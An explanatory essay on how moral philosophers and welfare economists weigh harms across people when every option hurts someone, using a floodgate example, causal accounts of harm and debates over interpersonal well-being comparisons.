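# Weighing suffering across people when every option harms someone

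## What choice does a decision-maker face when every option harms someone?

Sometimes every option harms someone. A health service with a fixed budget can pay for one treatment only by refusing another, and an official in charge of flood defences may be able to keep water out of one district only by letting it into the next. The options differ in who is harmed, how many people are, and how much each one loses. Moral philosophers, and economists who judge policies by how well people fare under them, have proposed competing rules for choosing. Suffering counts against an option under all of these rules, but they differ in how they weigh one person's suffering against another's.

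The first advice that comes to mind, to do the least harm, is not yet specific enough to follow, as a single invented case can show.

### The flood

Suppose an engineer controls two floodgates on a rising river. If she leaves both closed, the water will reach a town in the north, where 30 people will each lose a leg. If she opens the east gate, the water will go east instead and kill one person. If she opens the south gate, it will spread over a plain and give a million people a headache that lasts a day. She can open one gate or neither, and she knows what will follow in each case. Nobody in the region caused the flood or has a special tie to her, and everyone was equally well off before the rain.

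To do any arithmetic she needs weights. Let a lost leg count 10, a death 100 and a day's headache 0.001.

| Option | Who suffers | Weight of each harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gates closed | 30 people lose a leg | 10 | 300 |
| Open the east gate | 1 person dies | 100 | 100 |
| Open the south gate | 1,000,000 people have a headache for a day | 0.001 | 1,000 |

These weights are stipulations, not measurements, chosen so that the rules give different answers. Anyone who adds them up makes the contestable assumption that 100,000 headaches are as bad as a death.

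Even with the table, the engineer cannot simply do the least harm, because she must first decide what to measure harm against. The table compares each option with a dry region, and on that comparison all three harm someone. Compared with what happens if she does nothing, keeping the gates closed harms nobody, so she would do the least harm by leaving them closed while thirty people lost their legs. She also needs a way to compare a headache in one person with a lost leg in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, we can find out what one person prefers by asking what she would choose, but not whether her preference is stronger than someone else's. The table's totals are meaningful only if harms to different people can be added together. The engineer must also decide whether some ways of bringing about a smaller harm, such as killing a person, are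 ruled out from the start.

### What the weights stand for

The weights stand for losses of well-being, which is how well a person's life or condition is going for that person. Well-being can be negative, as it is for someone in unending agony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes such a life as worse for that person than no life at all.

Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists in, and their disagreement would affect the weights in the engineer's table. Hedonists identify well-being with the balance of pleasure over pain, so they would weigh the loss of a leg by the pain and lost enjoyment that follow. Desire theorists would weigh it by which of the person's wants go unmet. Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, and might count the loss of mobility as a harm in itself. If a northerner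 adapts and is as cheerful as ever a year later, she has lost fairly little according to the hedonist but possibly a good deal according to the objective-list theorist.

### Adding the harms

An engineer who adds up the harms opens the east gate, since its total of 100 is the smallest. In *Relevance and Non-consequentialist Aggregation*, Kelleher (2014) calls this reasoning interpersonal aggregation, which means combining and weighing several people's gains and losses to decide what ought to be done. In its unrestricted form, called full aggregation, enough small harms to many people can always outweigh a great harm to one.

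Adding suffering across people is most closely associated with utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism. Consequentialism is the broader view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides classic utilitarianism into many separate claims, and the engineer who opens the east gate relies on several of them. She assumes that the right act is the one with the best consequences, not merely good ones. She works out the value of an outcome from the values of its parts, using the total rather than the average, and she counts a given loss the same whoever bears it.

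Most of these claims are logically independent, so a consequentialist can accept some and reject others. For example, she could judge each outcome by the worst thing that happens to anyone in it, without adding up harms across people, so an objection to adding is not by itself an objection to consequentialism.

Adding up suffering is also different from counting the people harmed. If only 50,000 people lived in the south, their headaches would total 50, and a decision-maker who added up the suffering would open the south gate, harming 50,000 people to spare one. This is why the old slogan about the greatest happiness for the greatest number is misleading.

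The result also depends on the weights. If a death counts as 400 instead of 100, the closed gates have the smallest total. If a death stays at 100 but a headache counts as 0.00005, the south gate has the smallest total, at 50. Anyone who decides by adding up harms has to defend the sizes of the weights as well as their order.

### Looking at the worst harm to any one person

Minimax is the rule of choosing the option whose worst harm to any single person is smallest. The worst harm is a death if the east gate is opened, a lost leg if the gates stay closed, and a headache if the south gate is opened. A decision-maker following minimax would therefore open the south gate, whether that caused a million headaches or a billion. Minimax depends much less on the exact weights than adding does, because any weights that treat a death as worse than a lost leg and a lost leg as worse than a headache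 give the same answer.

The moral theory called contractualism also chooses the south gate, but for a different reason. Philosophers now mostly use the word in a narrow sense, for the view T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains why the million southerners cannot pool their headaches. Each person objects only on her own behalf, and we compare her objection with the others one at a time. She cannot reasonably reject a principle that burdens her if every alternative burdens somebody else more. So a reasonable southerner withdraws her complaint about her headache when she learns that the alternatives would take a northerner's leg or an easterner's life.

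Contractualism still differs from minimax, because it lets people object to how a burden reaches them as well as to its size. People could reject a principle that sent the water south because of the southerners' race, even though a random choice might have given the southerners the same headaches.

Much of the literature describes these choices as contests between claims. A claim is a person's moral call on the decision-maker to spare them a harm, and claims compete when the decision-maker cannot satisfy them all. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) makes the strength of a claim depend on how much well-being the person would gain from help and how badly off they would be without it. Neither factor always outweighs the other, so a large loss can give someone moderately well off a stronger claim than a small loss gives someone in misery.

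Minimax, which is based on the size of harms, should be distinguished from maximin, which requires the decision-maker to do the best she can for whoever is worst off. Suppose one southerner already lives in such constant pain that she is worse off than a northerner with one leg would be. If the choice is between keeping the gates closed and opening the south gate, maximin would spare her the extra headache and let thirty people each lose a leg. Minimax would favor opening the south gate, because losing a leg is a greater harm than a headache. In the flood as first described, everyone starts equally well off, so the person with the most to lose has the strongest claim.

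### Ruling an option out

Every rule so far has compared all three options. Deontological ethics, the main rival to consequentialism, can rule one out before any comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), its most familiar forms hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. The standard example is a surgeon who must not kill a healthy patient for his organs, even to save five dying ones.

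The limit on the surgeon is a constraint. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, use the word for a moral restriction that may require someone not to do the most good and that does not come from a special relationship to the people affected. Some deontologists treat constraints as absolute. Others allow people to break them when nothing else will prevent a catastrophe, though thirty lost legs probably would not qualify.

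A constraint against killing excludes the east gate, which had the lowest total, but doesn't settle whether the engineer should open the south gate or keep both gates closed. If she compares the totals, she keeps them closed, because that total is 300 and the south gate's is 1,000. If she applies minimax, she opens the south gate. A stricter constraint against inflicting any injury would exclude the south gate too, so the gates would stay closed and the northerners would be harmed.

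It is debatable whether the constraint covers opening a gate, because the engineer redirects a flood she did not start. Many deontologists accept that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five workmen and towards one, because he only redirects an existing threat. But the trolley case involves five deaths against one. The choice at the east gate is between thirty leg injuries and one death, and the permission does not obviously extend to it.

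### Taking the options two at a time

The rules so far either add up every harm or consider only the worst one, and many people are uncomfortable with both. Voorhoeve illustrates this with two choices facing the manager of a public health system. In the first, she can save one young adult from dying of appendicitis or save some number of young adults from paraplegia. In the second, she can save the same young adult or spare some number of people a mild day-long headache. Utilitarians think she should let him die in either case if the number is large enough, while maximin requires her to save him in both, whatever the number. Voorhoeve argues that she should let him die to prevent enough cases of paraplegia, but not to prevent any number of headaches. According to Kelleher, most non-consequentialists agree with Voorhoeve about both cases.

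Both answers rest on partial aggregation, the rule that smaller harms can together outweigh a greater one only if each is severe enough in comparison with it. Mann (2026) describes the test as pairwise, meaning that a weaker claim counts only if it is close enough in strength to the stronger one to be relevant to it.

To apply this to the flood, the engineer must also assume that a lost leg is relevant to a death, but that a headache is relevant to neither a death nor a lost leg. We can then consider the engineer's choice with one option removed at a time.

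| Options available | Adding | Minimax | Partial aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed gates or east gate | East gate | Closed gates | East gate |
| Closed gates or south gate | Closed gates | South gate | South gate |
| East gate or south gate | East gate | South gate | South gate |

In the top row, the northerners' claims are relevant to the easterner's, so they add up, and 300 outweighs 100. Partial aggregation therefore gives the same answer as adding. In the other two rows, the southerners' claims are ignored because each is too weak to count against a leg or a life, so partial aggregation gives the same answer as minimax.

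When all three options are available, a decision-maker following either partial aggregation or minimax chooses the south gate, so an observer could easily mistake the two for the same rule. If the south gate is rusted shut, a decision-maker following minimax keeps the east gate closed, while one following partial aggregation opens it.

The disagreement between partial aggregation and minimax in the top row depends on the stipulation that a lost leg is relevant to a death, which is open to challenge. Voorhoeve's own example is paraplegia, a graver injury, and he notes that Frances Kamm, who holds a similar view, denies that even paraplegia is relevant to death in every context. If a lost leg is not relevant, the two views agree in all three rows.

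### Better outcomes and right acts

Which of the three outcomes is best is a separate question from what the engineer ought to do. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* illustrates the difference with a household example. A leak under the sink matters more than a wobble in the kitchen table, even if the table is easy to fix and repairing the leak would require digging so dangerous that it isn't worth doing. Similarly, one can ask how bad a million headaches are before considering what the engineer should do with the gate.

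A consequentialist who thinks people should bring about the best outcome knows what to do once she knows which outcome is best. But a deontologist can agree that one death is a better outcome than thirty lost legs and still hold that opening the east gate would be wrong.

Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds the same division among defenders of partial aggregation. Larry Temkin's version is about which outcomes are better or worse, while those of Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve are about whom we ought to save. The positions can also be combined in more ways than people often assume. A consequentialist can believe that no number of headaches is as bad as a death, and aim at the best outcome on that view. Someone who adds up harms when deciding whom to save can also accept a ban on killing. Tomlin observes that even if we ought to let one person die to save enough people from headaches,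 it does not follow that we may kill him to save them.

Suppose the engineer has a boat instead of gates and can send it either to the thirty northerners or to one person drowning in the east. On both adding and partial aggregation, she should send it north. But it doesn't follow that she may open a gate that drowns the easterner. Voorhoeve limits his discussion to public action against naturally occurring harms, so his version of partial aggregation supports opening the east gate only if we also assume that killing the easterner is no worse than failing to rescue him.

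## What counts as harming someone, and compared with what?

Before the engineer can total the harms, she has to choose a baseline, the situation she compares each outcome with. In her table, she used a dry region as the baseline, though no setting of the gates could produce one.

### The comparative account

Most work on harm starts from the counterfactual comparative account, which *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes as the most widely accepted definition. On this account, an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. The size of the harm is how much better off she would have been. If the engineer opens the east gate, the easterner dies and would otherwise have lived, so the engineer harms the easterner.

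It is not always clear what "otherwise" refers to. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a case in which the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. Batman is better off than if the Joker had sprayed both eyes, which he would have done instead, but worse off than if the Joker had left him alone, which was also possible.

The comparative account also has trouble with preemption, where one cause produces a loss that a second cause would otherwise have produced. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body, and the cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which is hard to believe. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone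 mistakenly bombs a refugee camp, killing people whom rebels were about to kill anyway. The bombing left the refugees no worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet it surely harmed them.

Bradley's other main objection concerns failures to benefit. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the comparative account Batman has harmed him, though Batman seems only to have failed to benefit him. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) lists such cases among the most serious challenges to the account. They matter when resources are short, because if every failure to benefit were a harm, a health service would harm each patient whose treatment it could have bought with money it spent on someone else.

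Bradley concluded that philosophers should give up the notion of harm, which he called "a Frankensteinian jumble". Others have tried to repair the comparative account. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* defends a version designed to handle preemption. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* argues that the counterexamples arise from judging every act by the same criterion, and proposes prioritizing the alternatives that bear on the question a situation raises for the person affected. Beckers and colleagues instead define harm using a formal theory of causation.

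### Causes, contrasts and defaults

Theorists of causation dealt with preemption long before theorists of harm did, and Beckers and colleagues borrow their solution. They begin with a causal model, which is a list of variables and an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. Once the modeller fixes the outside circumstances, called the context, the equations determine the value of every variable. In Batman's case, the variables represent whether he has a heart attack, whether it kills him, whether the cannonball kills him, and whether he dies. The cannonball can kill him only if his heart is still beating.

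Beckers and colleagues then test for causation. The simplest test is to change the suspected cause and see whether the outcome changes. Batman's heart attack fails this test, because without it the cannonball would have killed him. They use a more permissive test, which lets us hold other variables at their actual values. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he survives, so the heart attack caused his death. The test always compares one act with a particular alternative, and one outcome with another.

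Finally, they give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person, and set a default utility. An act harms someone if it leaves her below the default and if doing it rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default explains why Batman may keep his golf clubs. Nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect them, so his default is having no clubs, and he has not fallen below it. But suppose Batman is a professional golfer and Robin is his caddy, who has received a new set at the start of every season. Then Robin's default plausibly includes the clubs, and Batman harms him by keeping them.

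Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage and offer no general method for choosing the default. They suggest that when people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life, they may be disagreeing about the default. That is a fair diagnosis, but it doesn't help resolve the dispute. Anyone who uses the definition still needs a view about what people are entitled to expect.

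Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to cover how much harm an act does. Let u(o) be the utility of the actual outcome, u(o′) the utility of the contrasting outcome, and d the default. Relative to that contrast, the harm is:

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

So we measure the harm by subtracting what the person actually got from the default or the contrasting outcome, whichever is lower. A negative result counts as zero. If several contrasts pass the causal test, the harm is the largest result, and if none passes, there is no harm.

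Their tipping example shows why the formula needs both terms. Alice's restaurant bill is $100, and the customary tip is 20%. The waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100, so the default is 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash and no way to get more. If she leaves all of it, the waiter gets less than the default, but she does him no harm because she couldn't have given him more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. It is measured against the $5 she could have left because that is less than the $20 he would normally expect.

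Now suppose she has $30. She must give the waiter all of it to maximise his utility, but any tip of $20 or more does him no harm. Someone who only wants to avoid harm has no reason to tip more than the default $20.

### When every option hurts

The definition gives a less obvious answer when the alternative was worse. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that comes upon a stationary car on a highway. Its passenger, Bob, has no time to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

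Steering into the fence left Bob better off than doing nothing would have. But Bob did not hit the stationary car, and if we hold that fixed and remove the fence, he is unhurt. If the default is being unhurt, the car did him 0.5 of harm. Beckers and colleagues add a category of strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out worse. The manufacturer can then admit that the car harmed Bob and still argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that he could have swerved and avoided injury if the car had alerted him. If he is right about his driving, whether the harm was strict depends on whether the modeller includes that third option.

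To apply the definition to the flood, we can take each person's default to be escaping the water unhurt. Each northerner would keep both legs if the engineer opened either gate, the easterner would live if she left the east gate closed, and the southerners would have no headaches if she left the south gate closed. Every victim would have been spared under some alternative, so the totals are again 300, 100 and 1,000, as in the engineer's original table. The definition allows a different contrast for each person, so it doesn't require an option that keeps the whole region dry, which the engineer never had.

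### Minimising harm and maximising expected utility

Beckers and colleagues also consider a case that, unlike the tipping example, involves risk. A doctor can prescribe medication or operate. Medication keeps the patient stable without curing him, for a utility of 0.5. Surgery kills him with probability p, for a utility of 0, and otherwise cures him completely, for a utility of 1. The expected utility of surgery is 1 − p, so a doctor who maximises expected utility will operate whenever p is below 0.5.

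Suppose p is 0.1. If the default is full health, medication harms the patient whenever surgery would have cured him, so its expected harm is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Surgery harms him if it kills him, but medication would have given him a utility of only 0.5, so the expected harm of surgery is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Surgery therefore has lower expected harm and higher expected utility. Beckers and colleagues give the expected harms as 0.5 and p, which count only the shortfall from the default. The figures here are lower because they use the full formula, but the choice is the same.

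If the patient has been taking the medication for years and is used to life on it, a default of 0.5 seems reasonable. Medication then does no harm, while surgery still has an expected harm of 0.05. A doctor who minimises harm therefore prescribes medication, although its expected utility is 0.5 and that of surgery is 0.9.

Beckers and colleagues think this reflects a sensible reluctance to risk a bad outcome when another option is certain to be good enough. Many patients might agree if the risk were one in ten. But the doctor would choose medication even if surgery killed only one patient in a million, because improvements above the default don't count. This is a good reason to consider benefits as well when minimising harm.

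### A default action, and the two treatments

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical policy, rather than against a default level of utility. The harm of an act is the expected amount by which it leaves the person worse off than she would have been under the default action. When she is better off, they count that separately as a benefit.

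Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an act and the default is the act's expected benefit minus its expected harm. Someone who maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues model agents who are more reluctant to do harm as maximising U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ measures aversion to harm. Such an agent demands 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm.

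Richens and colleagues motivate their account of harm with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Patients have an 80% chance of surviving on either treatment, yet Richens and colleagues observe that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Beckers and colleagues agree that treatment 1 does less harm, but they arrive at different figures for the harm.

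| Out of 100 patients | Treat nobody | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmed, if the default action is no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmed, if the default utility is that of a cure (Beckers and colleagues) | 46 | 16 | 20 |

The figures assume that a patient's responses to the disease and to each treatment are independent. Beckers and colleagues do not calculate the 46, but by the same reasoning, 46 of the 50 patients who die untreated would have survived with at least one of the treatments.

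The other figures come from the 20 patients whom treatment 2 kills. Ten would have survived without treatment, six would have died untreated but been cured by treatment 1, and four would have died whatever the doctor did. Richens and colleagues compare treatment 2 only with no treatment, so they count only the first ten. Beckers and colleagues count all 20. They include the last four, who are in Batman's position, because the treatment killed them before the disease could.

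Treatment 1 kills nobody. The disease kills 20 of the patients who receive it, but all 20 would also have died untreated, so Richens and colleagues find no harm. Beckers and colleagues also compare treatment 1 with treatment 2, which would have saved 16 of the 20, and they count those 16 as harmed. Treatment 2 would have killed the other four. Beckers and colleagues do not count them, because no alternative would have saved them and treatment 1 did not cause their deaths.

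Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, even though half her patients die. They argue that she would then prefer treating nobody to giving treatment 2, contrary to established medical practice. That follows if she only minimises harm. Under the rule Richens and colleagues propose, treating nobody scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, where λ is the weight on harm. She would withhold treatment 2 only if λ were above 3, meaning that she required it to save more than four patients for each one it killed. The objection therefore counts against choosing a treatment by its harm figure alone, but much less against the full rule.

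Beckers and colleagues also point out that if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and gives a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction has done no harm, since she performed the default action. One could answer that this result means only that an act is no worse than itself, and that comparing the drug with no treatment would show the harm. But someone then has to choose the right comparison for each question, much as Beckers and colleagues have to choose a default utility.

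Their own figure of 16 is also open to challenge. Treatment 1 leaves nobody worse off than the disease would have, so the 16 arguably missed a benefit, as Robin did. That depends on whether patients are entitled to the treatment that would have worked for them, even when nobody could have known which one it was.

The choice of baseline can decide which gate the engineer opens. Suppose she takes closed gates as the default action and adds up the scores across people. Closed gates score −300, and opening the east gate scores −100 − 100λ, because the easterner's death now counts as both a loss and a harm. She opens the east gate if λ is below 2 and keeps it closed if λ is above 2. Beckers and colleagues can get a similar effect by adjusting defaults. For example, they take each person's current health as the default and conclude that killing a healthy man for his organs does more harm than letting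 five patients die. They also allow for weighting probabilities and for penalising harm concentrated on one group.

### Is an option that harms nobody always permissible?

Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, argues that when an agent's choice affects who will exist, there are significant drawbacks to assuming that an option that harms nobody is permissible. This assumption may seem safe whatever baseline is used to define harm.

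Campbell recognises two kinds of harm. An option results in comparative harm to someone if she would also exist and be better off under an alternative. It results in existential harm if her life is bad on balance and she would never have existed under some alternative. Both kinds include harm that the agent merely allows. A harm-avoidance theory is any theory that permits every option resulting in neither kind of harm, a commitment Campbell calls Harmless Permission.

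Such theories appeal to philosophers who think it is wrong to create a miserable person but not wrong to decline to create a happy one. Creating the miserable person results in harm, but a happy person who is never created cannot be harmed.

The simplest harm-avoidance theory, on which agents should minimise total harm, has a strange consequence. Suppose the first option creates no one and leaves Anne with a well-being of 1. The second gives her 10 and creates Bob, also at 10. The third creates Bob at 1,000 but leaves Anne at −2,000. If harm is measured against each person's best option, the first option harms Anne by 9, the second harms Bob by 990, and the third harms Anne by 2,010, so the theory requires the first. Yet the second is better for Anne and gives Bob a good life. It counts as harming Bob only because he would have been better off under the third option, which nobody should choose.

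Michael McDermott and Joe Horton have proposed more sophisticated theories that avoid this result, but Campbell argues that every harm-avoidance theory conflicts with at least one of four plausible principles:

- Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition: it is impermissible to choose an option under which everyone has a bad life if another would make all those people better off and add others, with everyone enjoying equally good lives.
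- Less-Improvable Life Acceptance: suppose one option harms at most one person, and a second, which would be worse for her, is not required when those are the only two options. Adding further options does not make the second one required, so long as the first still harms nobody else.
- Limit Permissible Harm: a permissible option cannot harm arbitrarily many more people than every alternative while also harming each of them by arbitrarily more.
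- No Dilemmas: at least one of the options is permissible.

The conflict appears in a choice that affects Ella, who exists whatever happens, and a large number of people who may never exist.

| Option | Ella's well-being | Well-being of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | They never exist |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

When only options 1 and 3 are available, Ella exists either way and is better off under option 1, so option 1 results in no harm as Campbell defines it, even though she is miserable. Harmless Permission therefore makes option 1 permissible, which means option 3 is not required. If option 2 is also available, option 1 does harm Ella, but option 3 would be even worse for her, so by Less-Improvable Life Acceptance option 3 is still not required. No Dilemmas then implies that option 1 or option 2 is permissible. But Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition rules out option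 1, because the only life in it is Ella's and her life is bad. Limit Permissible Harm rules out option 2 if there are enough other people and each would gain enough from option 3. In that case, neither option 1 nor option 2 is permissible, which is a contradiction, so one of the principles or Harmless Permission must be rejected.

Campbell considers giving up No Dilemmas the least promising way out, and giving up Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition the next least promising. A defender could reject Limit Permissible Harm by giving Ella's interests absolute priority over those of people whose existence depends on the choice, as long as those people would have good lives. But an agent would then have to raise one existing person from 99 to 101 even if this left any number of new people at 1 when they could have had 99.

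Harmless Permission also looks doubtful, because it is odd to say that Ella suffers no harm at −9 merely because the only alternative is −10. Campbell notes that some philosophers recognise intrinsic harm, which consists in being in a bad state, such as pain, whatever the alternatives. But he doubts that rejecting Harmless Permission would rescue the view that there is no duty to create happy people. If there is no such duty, it is hard to see how anyone could be required to make Ella worse off to create them, so the same conflict returns.

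The proof depends on the possibility of creating people. If the others also existed under option 1, with less than 1,000 each, option 1 would harm them compared with option 3, and Harmless Permission would no longer apply. When the same people exist whatever the agent does, an option is harmless in Campbell's sense only if it is at least as good for each person as every alternative. The engineer has no such option, because each setting of the gates leaves somebody worse off than another setting would. Campbell's result therefore doesn't affect her choice, though it could affect a government choosing between policies that determine who will be born.

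## Can one person's suffering be measured against another's?

Once the engineer has chosen a baseline, she can tell who loses under each option. But her table also puts the losses on one scale, where a lost leg in the north is as bad as 10,000 headaches in the south. Different people would suffer these harms, so nobody can compare them by experiencing both.

### Levels and differences

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, separates two kinds of interpersonal comparison. We compare levels when we ask which of two people is worse off, and differences when we ask which of them would gain or lose more from a change. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, illustrate a comparison of levels by saying that each of them is better off today than the average slave in ancient Rome was. Their example of a comparison of differences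 is that if Donald gives $5 to buy a mosquito net for a child at risk of malaria, he loses less well-being than the child can expect to gain.

A decision-maker who adds up harms has to compare the sizes of people's losses. She doesn't need to know who is worse off, because a loss of 10 adds 10 to the total wherever the person started. If she follows maximin, which favors the option whose worst-off person fares best, she must know who is worst off under each option, but not by how much. A prioritarian thinks a given loss of well-being matters more the worse off the person who suffers it, so she has to compare people's levels of well-being as well as their losses.

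Suppose a nurse has two patients and one dose of a painkiller. The dose would raise Maya's well-being from 2 to 6 or Tom's from 5 to 8. A nurse who maximizes total well-being gives the dose to Maya, who gains 4 where Tom would gain 3. A nurse following maximin also chooses Maya, because the worse-off patient then ends up at 5 rather than 2. A prioritarian nurse might add up the square roots of the patients' well-being, so that a gain counts for more at a lower level, and she would also choose Maya.

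Economists often derive such numbers from a person's choices between gambles. If Tom would rather have moderate pain for certain than an even chance of agony or no pain, they infer that going from agony to moderate pain improves his life more than going from moderate pain to none. Harsanyi notes that Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls rejected this method in ethics because they thought such choices show only a person's attitude to gambling. Even without that objection, Tom's choices do not determine the unit or zero point of his scale. We could multiply all his numbers by 4, or add 10 to all of Maya's, and the new numbers would fit each patient's choices just as well.

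| Numbers used | Adding | Maximin | Adding square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | Maya gets the dose | Maya gets the dose | Maya gets the dose |
| Tom's multiplied by 4 | Tom gets the dose | Maya gets the dose | Tom gets the dose |
| 10 added to Maya's | Maya gets the dose | Tom gets the dose | Tom gets the dose |

Multiplying Tom's numbers by 4 raises his gain from 3 to 12, so the sum now favours him. Adding 10 to Maya's numbers leaves her gain at 4 but makes Tom the worse-off patient, so maximin now favours him. The prioritarian nurse changes her mind in both cases. Minimax compares losses, so like the sum it depends on differences. If missing the dose counts as a loss, minimax favours the same patient as the sum in all three rows.

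We could put the patients on one scale if we knew two conditions in which they were equally well off, but these matches are difficult to find. Suppose Maya with a migraine is exactly as badly off as Tom with a toothache, and the two are equally well off when healthy. Then the migraine harms Maya as much as the toothache harms Tom, and we could convert all their other gains and losses, much as the freezing and boiling points of water let us convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Harsanyi uses this reasoning to show that anyone who can measure differences within each life and accepts comparisons of levels between lives must also accept comparisons of differences between lives.

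### Robbins's doubt

We know our own feelings directly, but we have to infer other people's from what they say and do. In the 1930s this made the economist Lionel Robbins sceptical of comparing feelings between people. According to Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Robbins held that such comparisons are purely normative and have no scientific content, though he still thought normative analysis had an important role in economics. On this view, if the nurse decides that Maya needs the dose more, she is making a value judgement that no observation could show to be wrong.

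Many welfare economists responded by trying to judge policies without comparing people. They approved a policy if the winners could compensate the losers with money and still come out ahead, whether or not they did so. A policy that gives a billionaire $1,000 and costs a destitute family $900 passes this test. Greaves and Lederman argue that the test brings interpersonal comparisons back in, because it effectively assumes that an extra dollar adds the same well-being to every life, rich or poor. They call this assumption highly implausible.

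Harsanyi replies to Robbins that a judgement can be unreliable and still be meaningful. If he has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, he tries to work out which friend would enjoy it most, and he may get it wrong. He thinks philosophers and economists have greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's experiences of life's ordinary pleasures and calamities. He is less confident about unusual tastes. If a group of people claim to get great joy from a kind of abstract art that doesn't move him, he may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

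This reply shows that we make such comparisons and find them useful, but Robbins could agree with that. To answer him fully, we would have to say what makes a comparison true. A hedonist could appeal to similar brain states, and an objective-list theorist to similar circumstances. Someone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one prefers has a harder time, because Maya's preferences give one ranking of outcomes and Tom's give another, with no obvious link between the two.

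### Preferring one life to another

Harsanyi tried to explain how one person's well-being can be compared with another's. If everyone had the same psychology, he reasoned, comparisons would be easy, because each of us could ask how well off we would be with another person's resources. People differ, but their genes, upbringing and experience must explain the differences. If A is a person's situation and R is all the traits that affect how much well-being she gets from it, then her well-being is V(A, R), where the function V expresses psychological laws and is the same for everyone. Nobody knows V, so each of us has to estimate it, and Harsanyi expects the estimates to be worst for people whose culture is very different from our own.

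Greaves and Lederman explain how preferences could also provide comparisons between people. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Each might also have preferences about which diner to be. Makena might prefer eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. Philosophers call this an extended preference. It ranks one person's situation against another's, so it provides a comparison of levels. Preferences between gambles on such situations would provide comparisons of differences.

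One might object that Makena cannot have a preference about being Laurence, because she cannot be him. Greaves and Lederman think this objection is weaker than it looks. We readily say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, and people often have preferences they can't act on. Someone with an incurable illness, for example, would prefer to be well.

Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, also thinks the idea can be made to work. In *Harsanyi 2.0* (2011), he identifies gaps in Harsanyi's account and tries to fix them so that it can supply the numbers for social welfare functions, which are formulas for ranking policies by their effects on everyone's well-being. In later work he relies on sympathy. The person making the comparison cares about Laurence for his own sake and considers which life she would want for him, rather than imagining herself as him.

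These approaches have trouble when people disagree about which lives are better. Harsanyi believed that fully informed and rational people would all have the same extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman reject this, at least on the usual modest understanding of rationality. A competitive person might prefer being a sprinter to being a monk, and a contemplative person might prefer the reverse, even if both knew everything about the two lives.

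Their main objection is that a theory based on extended preferences must have one of three unwelcome results. It may fail to respect people's preferences about their own lives. For example, if the theory followed the majority and most people would rather be Laurence eating meat than Laurence eating fish, meat would be better for Laurence even though he prefers fish. It may instead leave a vast number of lives incomparable, as would happen if one life counted as better than another only when everybody agreed. A theory that avoids both results has what Greaves and Lederman call a deeply unattractive holism and ungroundedness. Roughly, what is better for one person then depends on a whole web of preferences that isn't grounded in anything more basic.

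They conclude that people who equate well-being with satisfied preferences should look for another foundation. Whether suffering can be compared across people remains an open question. If suffering is a feeling, Makena and Laurence could be in equally bad pain whatever anyone prefers, but we would still need a way to find out whether they are.

### Rough comparisons

Perhaps we can compare people's gains and losses without measuring them precisely. Pivato recalls that the economist Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. It clearly did not, even if we cannot say exactly how much anyone gained or lost.

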